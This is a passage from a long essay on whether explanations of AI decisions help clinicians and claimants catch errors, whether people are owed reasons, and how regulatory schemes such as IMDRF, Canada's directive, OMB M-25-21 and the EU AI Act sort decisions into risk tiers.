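Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the flat itself, so they didn't notice how strange it was. The participants were members of the public pricing flats, and a doctor who has used a score for years may not find it distracting. But it takes no special training to see that three bathrooms are too many for a one-bedroom flat.

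Although the visible formula hindered people trying to price a flat, it helped the researchers find its weaknesses. They designed the odd flats by looking at the weights and noticing that the formula would overvalue bathrooms. They would have found this much harder with a black box.

### Clinicians who saw a biased model's heatmaps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of the hospital's plan, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. The clinicians assessed two patients unaided and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model.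 One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

About half of the clinicians also saw an explanatory heatmap, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant areas, such as low-density bones. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant these explanations to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them and ignore the predictions.

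Clinicians working alone were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Their accuracy with the model's help, given below, is that figure plus the reported changes.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 percentage points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased model, and this difference could easily be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The interval allows for a modest benefit but rules out the recovery that the team had expected. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. Michigan Engineering shows one such patient, whom some clinicians diagnosed with pneumonia even though the heatmap highlighted an area outside the lungs.

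One reason may be that a heatmap shows which parts of an image a model uses but not how it uses them. In an example from Rudin, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph of a dog. A clinician who sees a patient's bones highlighted has to work out, while also diagnosing the patient, that the model is estimating age and that age is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia.

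Rudin also describes a network that had learned to recognise the word "portable" on X-rays, which showed the type of machine rather than anything about the patient. She says that even an explanation would have exposed the problem. It might well have done so for a researcher checking hundreds of images for signs of trouble, but treating the patient in one of them is a different job. Even researchers often need to know what to look for. According to *Mask of Truth*, techniques for detecting such shortcuts in medical images often cover only one type of bias and rely on prior knowledge of it.

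The experiment took place online, with no real patients and no colleagues to consult. Clinicians on a ward would have more to lose from a mistake, but they would also have less time.

### When people do correct a model

Many studies that report a benefit from explanations could not have detected whether explanations also lead people to accept wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the software's advice was correct. When the advice is always correct, anything that persuades people to follow it improves their accuracy, including an explanation that would be just as persuasive if the advice were wrong.

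Good studies are also scarce. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it reviewed (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.7 per cent with the software's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heatmap, but the last gain was not statistically significant. In another, 118 people found explanations easier to understand and trust if they showed how an image would have to differ to change the result. But these people were not medical experts, and greater trust does not help when the software is wrong.

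Two changes in the pricing experiments helped people who could see the formula. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates for all 12 flats before learning there would be a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes just as well as those who did not see it. In the fourth, some people saw a red warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning made people correct the model more and removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

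A radiologist could easily write down a diagnosis before seeing the software's. This is harder with the ward alert, because its main purpose is to find patients whom nobody has thought to assess. A warning about unusual cases would suit it better, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to produce one. Such a warning catches mistakes about rare patients but not a bias that affects common ones. It would not have helped Jabbour's clinicians, because 80-year-olds are common in hospital.

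The red warning described the flat rather than the model's reasoning, and people could confirm it at a glance. The benefit claimant could have checked her notice just as easily if it had named the employer, because she knew where she worked. Clinicians could not check a heatmap as directly against what they knew. These cases suggest that an explanation helps people catch errors when it contains a fact they can verify quickly, although none of these experiments compared explanations that contain such a fact with those that don't.

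### Matching the information to the fault

Different faults therefore call for different information, and often for a different reader.

| Fault | What is most likely to expose it | Who has to look, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Good treatment in the past makes sick patients look safe | An interpretable model trained on the same records | Doctors, before release |
| The model predicts the wrong thing, such as cost instead of illness | Documentation that names the target, then a test against the right outcome | The buyer or an auditor, before release |
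| An image model relies on something irrelevant | Separate test results for each hospital and group of patients, with heatmaps as a source of suspicions | Researchers, before release |
| An input is wrong | The inputs themselves, or a short list of those that mattered most | The user, at each decision |
| The case is unlike those in the training data | A warning about the case | The user, at each decision |

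Individual clinicians are badly placed to find a fault that affects a whole group of patients, because each sees only a few of those patients while also treating them. A release rule that requires an explanation with every output leaves these clinicians to find such faults. The rule would probably catch more faults if it required the developer to have someone study many explanations together. Epic's customers might have spotted the sepsis model's reliance on antibiotics this way.

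Whoever does that work should also test whether users read the explanations at all. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one such test, in which researchers shuffled the reasons accompanying a recommended insulin dose in ten cases without telling the clinicians. If clinicians accept a dose as readily with nonsensical reasons as with sensible ones, the reasons are not helping them check it.

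The explanation tool is a weak reason for the hospital to wait six months. The hospital could instead ask the vendor to train a simple, readable model on the same patient records and have a few experienced doctors and nurses review it. Rudin warns that good interpretable models take effort and expertise to build, but this one would not have to be as accurate as the alert. The rules that exposed the asthma problem, for example, were less accurate than the neural networks. A simple model could still miss a harmful pattern that only the complex one had learned, so the hospital would also need test results. Meanwhile, the vendor could show nurses the readings behind each alert and when they were taken, which is much easier to supply than an explanation.

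## Whether an explanation is owed even if it prevents no errors

An explanation tool would probably do little to help the hospital's nurses catch errors. But some philosophers think that anyone who makes an important decision about a person owes that person reasons, whether or not the reasons prevent a mistake. If they are right, the hospital may have to wait for the explanation tool, and a welfare office may have to give up an accurate system that cannot supply reasons. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London published a well-known argument against such a duty in medicine.

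### London's argument from drugs

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Doctors already use treatments without knowing how they work.
2. What justifies these treatments is evidence that they help patients.
3. Doctors may therefore use an opaque AI system if there is evidence that it helps patients.

Like Shah, London compares AI with drugs, including aspirin and lithium, as Da Silva notes in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) quotes London's warning that if hospitals put explanations ahead of accuracy, some patients will have diseases that go undiagnosed and others will have tests they don't need.

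Doctors use some drugs without knowing how they work, but they can usually say why they chose one for a particular patient. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium can tell the patient that he has bipolar disorder, that lithium prevented relapses in trials of people with the same condition, and that the alternatives have different side effects. If opaque software recommended lithium for him but not for another patient, it would not give this kind of reason. London can reply that doctors' reasons are unreliable, because people don't always explain their own decisions accurately. Buijsman accepts this but points out that colleagues can still judge and dispute the reasons a doctor gives.

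Not knowing how something works also creates risks. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for answers that people use without understanding them. A drug with an unknown mechanism may have dangerous side effects when combined with another drug. A hospital would run a similar risk if it used one opaque model to diagnose patients and another to decide who got a scarce treatment.

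London's second premise is about benefit, but his warning about undiagnosed diseases is about accuracy, and an accurate system may not benefit anyone. In an experiment Buijsman describes, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help and 53.9 per cent with software that was right 86 per cent of the time. When the software disagreed with them, they usually kept their own answer. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with more accurate software did worse than those with less accurate software, apparently because they made less effort.

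Doctors may also ignore a system because they can't understand it. Suppose doctors alone would catch 60 of 100 cases of a disease, an opaque model would catch 90 and a readable one 80. Suppose also that doctors follow the opaque model for a third of patients and the readable one for three-quarters. They would then catch 70 cases with the opaque model and 75 with the readable one, so the less accurate model would be better for patients.

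London's defenders can accept all of this, provided that researchers test the system together with the people who use it, as in the CONCERN trial. Buijsman concedes that a concern for outcomes is no reason to reject an opaque system that still gives better results in practice. He adds that organisations improve when people challenge their decisions, and that someone who accepts the facts but disputes the reasoning has to know what it was. But he admits that developers who learn why a model failed can often do little to fix it except retrain it.

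A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would help. Da Silva thinks a patient can consent to treatment without an explanation of any AI that the doctor relied on. In many places, doctors must tell patients about a treatment's risks, benefits and alternatives, but they need not say when nobody knows how it works. He would still have them disclose that an AI tool is opaque, along with any odd results from audits.

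London limits his claim to fields where people know little about the underlying causes. Those fields include much of medicine, but not welfare benefits, where legislators wrote the rules. An office that stops a payment should be able to say which rule it applied, so the comparison with lithium does not justify withholding an explanation.

### Public reason

Jocelyn Maclure, whose 2021 paper Da Silva discusses at length, argues on political grounds for a legal duty to explain. He draws on John Rawls's idea of public reason, roughly that political decisions need reasons that citizens with different religions and philosophies could all accept. Because citizens can only assess reasons they know about, Maclure would oblige organisations to show that they can explain and justify any algorithmic decision that affects people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

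Maclure also answers the objection that human minds are opaque. A judge may not know her own motives, but she has to give reasons in open court, lawyers can attack those reasons, and a higher court can overturn her ruling. Such institutions make up for the limits of individual judgement. He thinks nothing similar exists for opaque AI, because researchers cannot translate its calculations into reasons in ordinary language.

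Da Silva replies that medicine already has such institutions. A new tool may have to pass an ethics review, clinical trials, a regulator's safety review and an assessment of whether a public health system should pay for it. Professional guidelines and negligence law then limit how doctors use it. These steps produce reasons for using the tool without requiring anyone to know how it works. If public reason required that knowledge, it would rule out lithium too. If it requires only good reasons for allowing the tool, tests can provide them, and London would have no objection.

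Da Silva imagines a tool that has performed well on varied groups of patients, continues to do so on new data and leads to better long-term health than the average doctor's recommendations. Someone then applies an explanation method to it and gets a bizarre list of reasons. He would investigate the oddity but leave the tool on the market.

That seems right for a tool with such a record, but few tools have one. Da Silva acknowledges that critics often find regulators' standards of evidence too low and that some tools escape review. He proposes stricter testing and regular outside audits, and he defends opaque AI mainly for lower-risk uses. Hospitals widely used Epic's sepsis model before independent researchers tested it, so the hospitals could not have given the public the kind of reasons he has in mind.

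Test results can show why a hospital uses a tool, but not why the tool counted against a particular person. This matters when officials ration care. Da Silva thinks opaque AI can meet a common standard for fair rationing, which requires public and relevant reasons and a chance to appeal. But it is hard for patients to appeal a decision if they don't know what to dispute.

### Patients, claimants and refusals

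A patient with suspected sepsis and the staff treating him both want him to survive. A correct diagnosis helps him just as much if nobody can explain how the software reached it. He may get a reason anyway, because the ward alert only sends a nurse to his bed. If he then goes to intensive care, she can tell him that his oxygen is falling. Buijsman thinks what matters is that people can explain the final decision, even if they cannot explain a system that helped them reach it.

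The woman whose benefit stopped, by contrast, is legally entitled to the money if she meets certain conditions, and the office saves money if she gives up. Buijsman points out that she might want to challenge the data, the omission of a fact or the reasoning, and to do that she needs to know what the office relied on.

An explanation matters even when a refusal is correct. Suppose an office turns down a man because he has paid contributions for 21 months and the law requires 24. There is no error for an explanation to prevent. But if the office tells him the rule, he can apply again in three months, or decide that the rule is unfair and complain to his member of parliament. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy. She argues that people need explanations both to correct a system's mistakes and to plan their lives under its rules.

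The man needs a reason because the office has applied a rule to him and has the power to refuse him, whether or not anyone's life is at risk. The size of the payment affects how much work the office should put into its explanation, but even someone refused a parking permit should learn why. Giving the reason also takes little work when the rule is already written down.

A critic could answer that being able to plan is a benefit, so this is still an argument about outcomes. Another philosopher, Seth Lazar, would disagree. As Buijsman presents his view, the power of AI systems over people is legitimate only if those people are given explanations, and good outcomes cannot make up for a lack of them.

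The disagreement matters in practice if explanations reduce accuracy. Suppose an opaque system wrongly refuses 100 claimants a year and an explainable one wrongly refuses 150. If one in ten of those refused without reasons wins an appeal, the opaque system leaves 90 people without money they are entitled to. If six in ten of those given reasons win, the explainable system leaves only 60, so it is better on outcomes alone. If only two in ten win, it leaves 120. Anyone who thinks the office owes people reasons regardless of outcomes then has to say whether it should give them even though 30 more people would wrongly lose their benefit.

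Patients can be in the claimant's position too. An insurer may refuse to pay for rehabilitation, or a hospital may use its alert's scores to decide who gets the last intensive care bed. The patient who doesn't get the bed, or his family, has good reason to ask why, and "the score was lower" is a poor answer if nobody can say what lowered it.

Buijsman describes a way to use opaque AI without leaving refusals unexplained. At one health insurer, software pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Every refusal therefore comes from a person who can give reasons. WISeR, the Medicare pilot scheme, divides the work similarly. The arrangement is sensible, but employees who know that the software did not approve a claim may be suspicious of it from the start. Claimants whose cases go to employees also wait longer, and if the software sends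 them mostly claims from one group, that group will suffer most of the delay.

### What people say they want

Philosophers disagree about whether people are entitled to explanations, but researchers can ask people whether they want them. Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in 20 real uses. They gave the highest ratings to uses such as parole decisions and the lowest to organising photographs. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave average ratings of about 3.7 out of 5. In a fourth study, 84 people valued explanations more when the stakes were high or when the AI allocated something scarce. In a fifth, 261 people still rated explanations as more than moderately important for a system that was right 90 per cent of the time.

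The other two studies made participants choose by moving a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. Both groups, of 112 and 1,344 people, leaned towards accuracy, by about a quarter of the standard deviation of their answers. They leaned slightly further when stakes were high or resources scarce, although these effects were tiny in the larger study. The choice was unrealistic, since an AI that is never accurate is useless even if it can be fully explained. The results don't show how many people would give up explanations for a small gain in accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have biased the answers by defining accuracy in terms of mistakes.

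#### Two citizens' juries

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people much longer to think. Two juries of 18 people each, in Manchester and Coventry, spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, the 36 jurors voted for one of three systems.

| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
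|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, more accurate than an expert | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons fit the distinction between a patient and a claimant fairly well. For stroke diagnosis, they wanted to save lives and noted that patients rarely ask how doctors reached it. For recruitment, they thought rejected applicants should learn how to improve, and doubted that a job always has one best candidate. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and wanted an explanation that could help offenders reform.

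The kidney vote fits less well, because a transplant system also decides who goes without. One juror said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." A patient who has waited three years for a kidney that goes to someone else may feel differently. The choice of witnesses may have influenced the votes. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other cases, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts rather than from applicants or defendants.

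Doctors may want explanations more than patients do. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88 per cent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, although the survey did not ask them to give up any accuracy for it.

#### Welfare claimants

In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed the people whom welfare decisions affect most. Their three studies had 3,249 participants and concerned speed rather than explanations. In the first two, participants rated their preference between a public servant and an AI that decided faster but wrongly refused more claims, from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some participants instead guessed how the other group would answer.

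| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987, of whom 20% claimed benefits | 1,462, of whom 48% claimed Universal Credit |
| Extra wrongful refusals that people accepted for each week saved | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Claimants' support for AI, compared with other people's | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Other people's guesses about claimants' support | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
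| Claimants' guesses about other people's support | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low, which could be chance |

The gaps are small, but they persisted in Britain even though the researchers paid people for accurate guesses. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits, did not noticeably improve the guesses. In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave accuracy nearly as much weight as other people did, but gave speed only about half as much. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about something else that other people fail to recognise. That could include getting reasons, but the studies did not test this.

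Some participants in the British study were also told that claimants could appeal to a public servant, but this made no significant difference to their preferences. People may still care about contesting decisions but see little value in an appeal, which may take months and does little for a claimant who does not know why the office refused her.

#### What a majority can decide

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a law requiring explanations for every AI decision might go against what citizens want, and the votes on stroke diagnosis support this conclusion. A hospital could reasonably infer from them that most patients would accept an opaque alert if it worked better. But the votes are not evidence that a hospital must choose between accuracy and explanations, because the organisers set the accuracy of each system to give jurors a clear choice. Rudin would dispute that real systems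 differ in this way.

A majority also cannot waive a claimant's right to an explanation on her behalf. A patient may decide for himself that he doesn't need an explanation, but most people who answer a survey about welfare will never have to appeal against a stopped payment. Even if a poll found that most people wanted shorter and cheaper criminal trials, defendants would still be entitled to hear the evidence against them. If officials want to know how much accuracy is worth giving up for explanations, they should start by asking people whose claims they have recently refused. None of these studies set out to do that.

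## Sorting decisions by the consequences of an error

Most of the citizens' jurors chose an unexplained system for stroke diagnosis but not for criminal justice, and a single rule for every use of AI would not reflect that difference. Regulators and standards bodies therefore sort decisions into tiers, so that decisions whose errors have similar consequences must meet the same requirements. A regulator can then delay an insulin calculator for more testing without delaying software that sends appointment reminders. The quality of the sorting depends on the quality of the information used, which often comes from the developer.

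### What determines a tier

Severity is the harm an error does if nobody corrects it. Ten units of insulin instead of one can kill a patient, while a reminder for the wrong day usually wastes an afternoon. Reversibility is whether a later correction undoes the harm. A wrongly frozen bank account is serious, but the bank can release the money, whereas a small scar is minor but permanent.

The time available to correct an error runs from when it happens until the harm becomes lasting. After an overdose of fast-acting insulin, staff may have an hour or two. If the welfare office had restored the stopped benefit in one week instead of seven, the error would probably have been non-critical. An organisation therefore has to compare the time available with the time it actually takes to find and fix its mistakes.

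The number of people an error affects matters more for software than for staff. A nurse who miscalculates a dose harms one patient, but a fault in a dose calculator can harm every patient with similar readings.

A tier should also reflect how much the output determines what happens next. If a pump delivers whatever dose the software calculates, nobody can stop a wrong one. If the software shows the dose to a nurse first, the nurse can stop a wrong one, but only if they notice it. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians made every diagnosis themselves, and a biased model still misled them.

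### Why likelihood is often left out

Risk usually means the chance of harm combined with its severity, but the original 2006 version of IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, required developers to assume that their software would fail, whatever the actual chance. That chance is hard to estimate. Engineers can measure how quickly a metal part wears out on thousands of identical parts, but a programming mistake is there from the first day and causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur. Nobody knows how often that will be until somebody has found the mistake.

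Developers also supply the estimates of how likely failure is, and a review is partly meant to check their confidence. If a developer could reach a lower tier by claiming that failure was unlikely, overconfident companies would face less scrutiny than cautious ones.

Past frequency is an even worse guide when someone causes the failure on purpose. NAMSA, a consultancy for medical device makers, notes that cybersecurity work focuses on how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness rather than on how likely harm is.

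These reasons are weaker for the everyday errors of a model that has learned from data. Edelson and colleagues could count how many of eCART's warnings came true, so a developer can estimate how often an alert will be wrong. Testers find it much harder to estimate the chance of a hidden fault, such as the Epic model's reliance on antibiotics. In the rule for judging gates, severity and numbers determine the monthly harm, and a review has to find out the chance of a fault. A good alert and a bad one will therefore start in the same tier. That is acceptable if the tier only decides how much evidence the developer must produce, because the developer of the good alert should be able to produce it.

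### How existing schemes combine these facts

#### Aircraft and medical devices

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. Software is level A if it could contribute to a catastrophe, which normally means many deaths and the loss of the aircraft. It is level B if it could contribute to serious or fatal injuries to a few people, and level C if it could cause discomfort or lesser injuries or significantly increase the crew's workload. A level D failure is a minor nuisance, and a level E failure has no effect on safety. The level also depends on the rest of the aircraft, because a fault in one altitude display is less dangerous if the pilot has a second, independent instrument.

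IEC 62304 has three classes for medical device software. Class C covers software that could contribute to death or serious injury, class B covers lesser injuries, and class A covers software that cannot lead to an unacceptable risk. Since a 2015 amendment, developers may take account of safeguards outside the software. A mechanical limit on how fast a pump can run, for example, could put its software in a lower class.

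The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, instead uses a matrix that combines the patient's condition (critical, serious or non-serious) with the role of the software's output (IMDRF, 2014). The output may treat or diagnose the patient, "drive" care by guiding what clinicians do next, or merely inform them. In FDA's summary of the matrix, software for critical conditions is in category IV if it treats or diagnoses, III if it drives care and II if it informs. Each step down in the seriousness of the condition lowers the category by one, to a minimum of I, and the number of patients does not affect the category.

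#### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government sorts its automated decisions into four levels. According to the 2023 text of its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Level I decisions often have reversible and brief effects on people's rights, health or economic interests, or on an ecosystem, while the effects of Level IV decisions are often irreversible and perpetual. The government amended the directive in June 2025 and added more detailed questions to the questionnaire that determines the level, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

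The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A project that scores up to 25 per cent is Level I, and one that scores more than 75 per cent is Level IV. Only 52 of the points are for the decision's impact, including how long its effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. Another 55 are for the data the system uses. A project could therefore score the maximum for impact, plus the maximum of eight for the type of decision, and still have only 60 points, or 36 per cent, which is Level II. A real project with such serious effects would surely score points elsewhere too, if only because it used personal data. But because the tool adds the points together, a low score for data can lower the level of a decision whose errors nobody can reverse.

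A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points for mitigation also gets 15 per cent taken off its risk score, so a project with 140 points drops to 119 and moves from Level IV to Level III. A minimum level for any decision with irreversible effects would be a simple remedy for both problems.

#### The US federal category

ML Strategies (2025) reports that in April 2025 the US government replaced several AI risk levels with a single "high-impact" category. Under M-25-21, a memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as people's rights, health or access to government services. OMB lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, and an agency that disagrees about one of its systems must document why.

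The memorandum does not apply to software that only follows rules written by people. It might not cover the system that mishandled veterans' survivors' benefits, which relied on preset rules, and it would not have covered Robodebt. Canada's directive covers rule-based systems, which makes more sense in a scheme that sorts by consequences, because losing income to a bad formula does a claimant the same harm whether or not a person wrote it.

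#### The EU's high-risk tier

AI is high-risk under the EU's AI Act in two cases. In the first, the AI is a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. In the second, the AI's use is on a list that includes hiring, public benefits and parts of criminal justice. When the European Commission adds a use to this list, it must consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it could affect and whether a person can override the system. Providers then only have to check whether their use is listed.

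Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the tier if it poses no significant risk of harm. For example, the system might perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, or prepare material for someone else's assessment. The provider makes this judgement and must document it. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies for the exception.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI now counts as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. AI that serves solely for convenience, efficiency or similar ends therefore qualifies only under the second test, which Mondaq's summary of the definition omits. For example, software that exists only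 to save battery power in an infusion pump is still a safety component if a fault in it could stop the pump. The change should therefore exempt few dangerous components, as long as providers recognise the danger.

### Six decisions under three schemes

The table applies three of these schemes to the same six decisions. It assumes that every system uses machine learning and, for the American column, that a federal agency runs it. Regulators could dispute some of the answers.

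| Decision | IMDRF matrix | US memorandum M-25-21 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | III | Presumed high-impact | High-risk, as a medical device |
| Insulin dose | IV if the software gives the treatment, III if it advises | Presumed high-impact | High-risk, as a medical device |
| Hospital appointment reminder | Not covered | Not high-impact | Not high-risk |
| Benefit suspension | Not covered | Presumed high-impact | High-risk, as a listed use |
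| Bail score | Not covered | Presumed high-impact | High-risk, as a listed use, or banned |
| Chatbot's answer about chest pain | Not covered unless its maker intends a medical use, then probably III | Unclear | Not high-risk unless its provider intends a medical use |

The IMDRF matrix ranks the sepsis alert below the automatic insulin dose because a nurse examines the patient between the alert and the treatment. The American and European schemes place both in a single upper tier. But an American agency could argue that the nurse's examination, not the alert, is the principal basis for treatment. If that argument held up, the alert would no longer be classed as high-impact. A European provider could not do this, because the exemption in Article 6(3) applies to listed uses and not to medical devices.

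The European position is safer here, because the nurse's examination can catch a false alarm but not a case that the software misses.

The benefit suspension and the bail score are missing from the IMDRF column because they are not medical, but their errors can still do harm. For a claimant who is rationing insulin, a stopped payment may be more dangerous than a mediocre medical app.

The American and European schemes differ on bail. OMB's memo M-25-21 lets a federal agency use a score if the agency follows the required safeguards, but it binds only federal agencies, and state and local courts make most American bail decisions. The AI Act bans systems that predict crime solely from a person's profile or personality traits, but allows tools that support a human assessment of facts linked to criminal activity. A score that uses past convictions might therefore be lawful under the Act, while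 one that uses only personality tests would not. Supporters of the ban could defend it even if the second score were more accurate, because they object to the practice as well as its errors.

The chatbot is the most troubling case. If it tells a man with a heart attack that he has indigestion, he may die before anyone can correct the mistake. The IMDRF matrix and the AI Act both depend on what the maker intends, so the same answer could be unregulated in a general chatbot and high-risk in an app for emergency triage. OMB presumes that AI for patient diagnosis is high-impact, but its list concerns decisions by agencies, and here the patient decides whether to call an ambulance. Canada's scheme would probably not cover the chatbot either, because it applies to decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope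 of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

All three schemes leave the appointment reminder in the lowest position or out altogether. That is right for nearly every reminder.

### Cases that two tiers handle badly

#### A late scan

Suppose a hospital's scheduling software misclassifies a referral for a suspicious breast lump as routine and books a scan in four months instead of two weeks. A clerk could fix the mistake in a minute, so it looks non-critical. But the patient does not know that she should have had an earlier date, and the clerk has no reason to check, so the cancer may have spread by the time of the scan.

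OMB recognises this danger in its general discussion of risk, where it mentions AI that "silently declines to take an action". But OMB classes AI as high-impact only when the AI is a principal basis for a decision, and a hospital may not consider a routine booking a decision.

The hospital would do better to separate urgent referrals from the rest than to treat all scheduling software as life-critical, which would delay useful tools for booking eye tests and physiotherapy. Staff could also compile a weekly list, without using the scheduling software, of suspected cancer patients who have no appointment within two weeks. They would then find the error within days, and it would be non-critical for as long as somebody read the list. Developers who apply the amended IEC 62304 reason similarly when they take account of a safeguard outside the software.

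#### Small losses for millions of people

One fault might underpay ten million families by £3 a month for a year, so that each family loses £36 and together they lose £360 million. Another might wrongly withhold £6,000 from each of 500 families, or £3 million in all. Officials who sort faults by the loss per family would rank the second as worse, while those who sort by the total loss would rank the first as 120 times worse.

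Most people would probably help the 500 families first, because £36 makes little difference to most households, though it does to some. If a £36 loss leads to an eviction for only one family in 10,000, 1,000 families lose their homes. A small average loss is therefore a poor reason to put a very large system in a low tier. Officials need to estimate how many of the people affected have no savings to cover the loss.

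The Government of Canada suggests that departments review their assessments more often when a system affects many people. This helps them find a fault sooner, but it doesn't raise the system's level.

#### Minor outputs that feed major decisions

In August 2026 the director of the US government's personnel office advised federal agencies to use AI more in hiring. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, considers AI that drafts interview questions and plans for scoring applicants. A badly worded requirement in such a draft could exclude good applicants from every later competition for the job, even if the officials who applied it did nothing wrong. A draft may therefore not be a low-tier output, even though it rejects nobody itself.

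Kupor would normally leave such drafting out of the high-impact category if officials check the draft against the job's real duties before using it and document the check. Otherwise, he would treat it as high-impact. This suggests that an output should generally go in the tier of the most serious decision that relies on it, unless someone independently checks it first. Aviation engineers already use a similar rule, setting a program's level by the worst failure it could contribute to.

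The choice of rule matters for translation. OMB presumes that AI translation is high-impact when it directly informs an agency's decision, while a recital of the AI Act gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work that may qualify for the exception. Suppose the software drops the word "not" from a foreign doctor's letter about a disability claim. An official who reads only the translation can't notice the error. OMB's approach is better for that letter, although it also requires agencies to apply safeguards to a great many harmless translations.

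The delayed scan and the stopped benefit both suggest a third tier, for errors that do lasting harm unless someone corrects them by a known deadline. More tiers would mean more boundaries to argue about, but with only two, a developer gains more by winning the argument, because moving a decision to the lower tier removes all the upper tier's requirements at once.

### How systems end up in the wrong tier

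#### A change of wording

Under the IMDRF scheme, according to the consultancy RegDesk, a manufacturer determines its software's category from its own statement of the software's purpose, which covers the patient's condition and the role of the output. A company could therefore change the category by rewording the statement, without changing the code or, possibly, how nurses use the product. Describing the product as an alert that "identifies early signs of sepsis" would put it in category III. Saying that it "provides additional information" to staff who suspect sepsis would put it in category II. If the company also limited the description to patients in a stable condition, it could argue for category I.

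A regulator can reject a description that doesn't fit the product. Developers still need to be able to state a purpose, because nobody can test software for every use. But a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence of how customers use the product, and classify it by that use if it differs from the stated purpose.

#### Unknown answers

When officials don't know the answer to a question on Canada's questionnaire, the Government of Canada tells them to choose the option with the lowest score. One group of questions concerns the algorithm, including whether it can explain how it reaches its outputs. A department will probably know fewer of the answers if it buys a secret model than if it buys a documented one, so secrecy could put the system in a lower tier.

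Departments must complete the questionnaire again before a system goes into use, and they may have to supply evidence for their answers. Those rules may catch some mistakes. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be simpler, because departments would then have a reason to demand documentation from vendors.

#### Reviews that exist on paper

A human check can also move an AI use into a lower tier without making anyone safer. OMB says that a use may be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. Kupor accepts this, but argues that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. On his account, even AI that scores and ranks job applicants can stop counting as high-impact with this kind of review, but it must be classified as high-impact again if officials simply approve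 its output.

Kupor's distinction is right, but it is hard to apply from the files, because an official who has accepted the AI's ranking can easily write a convincing justification afterwards. He also begins by warning agencies that they may be losing efficiency by not using AI, so they will want to find that their reviews are independent. They could test this by asking officials to assess one sample of applicants before seeing the AI's ranking and another after. If the officials agree with the AI far more often in the second sample, their judgement is not very independent.

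#### Gradual changes in use

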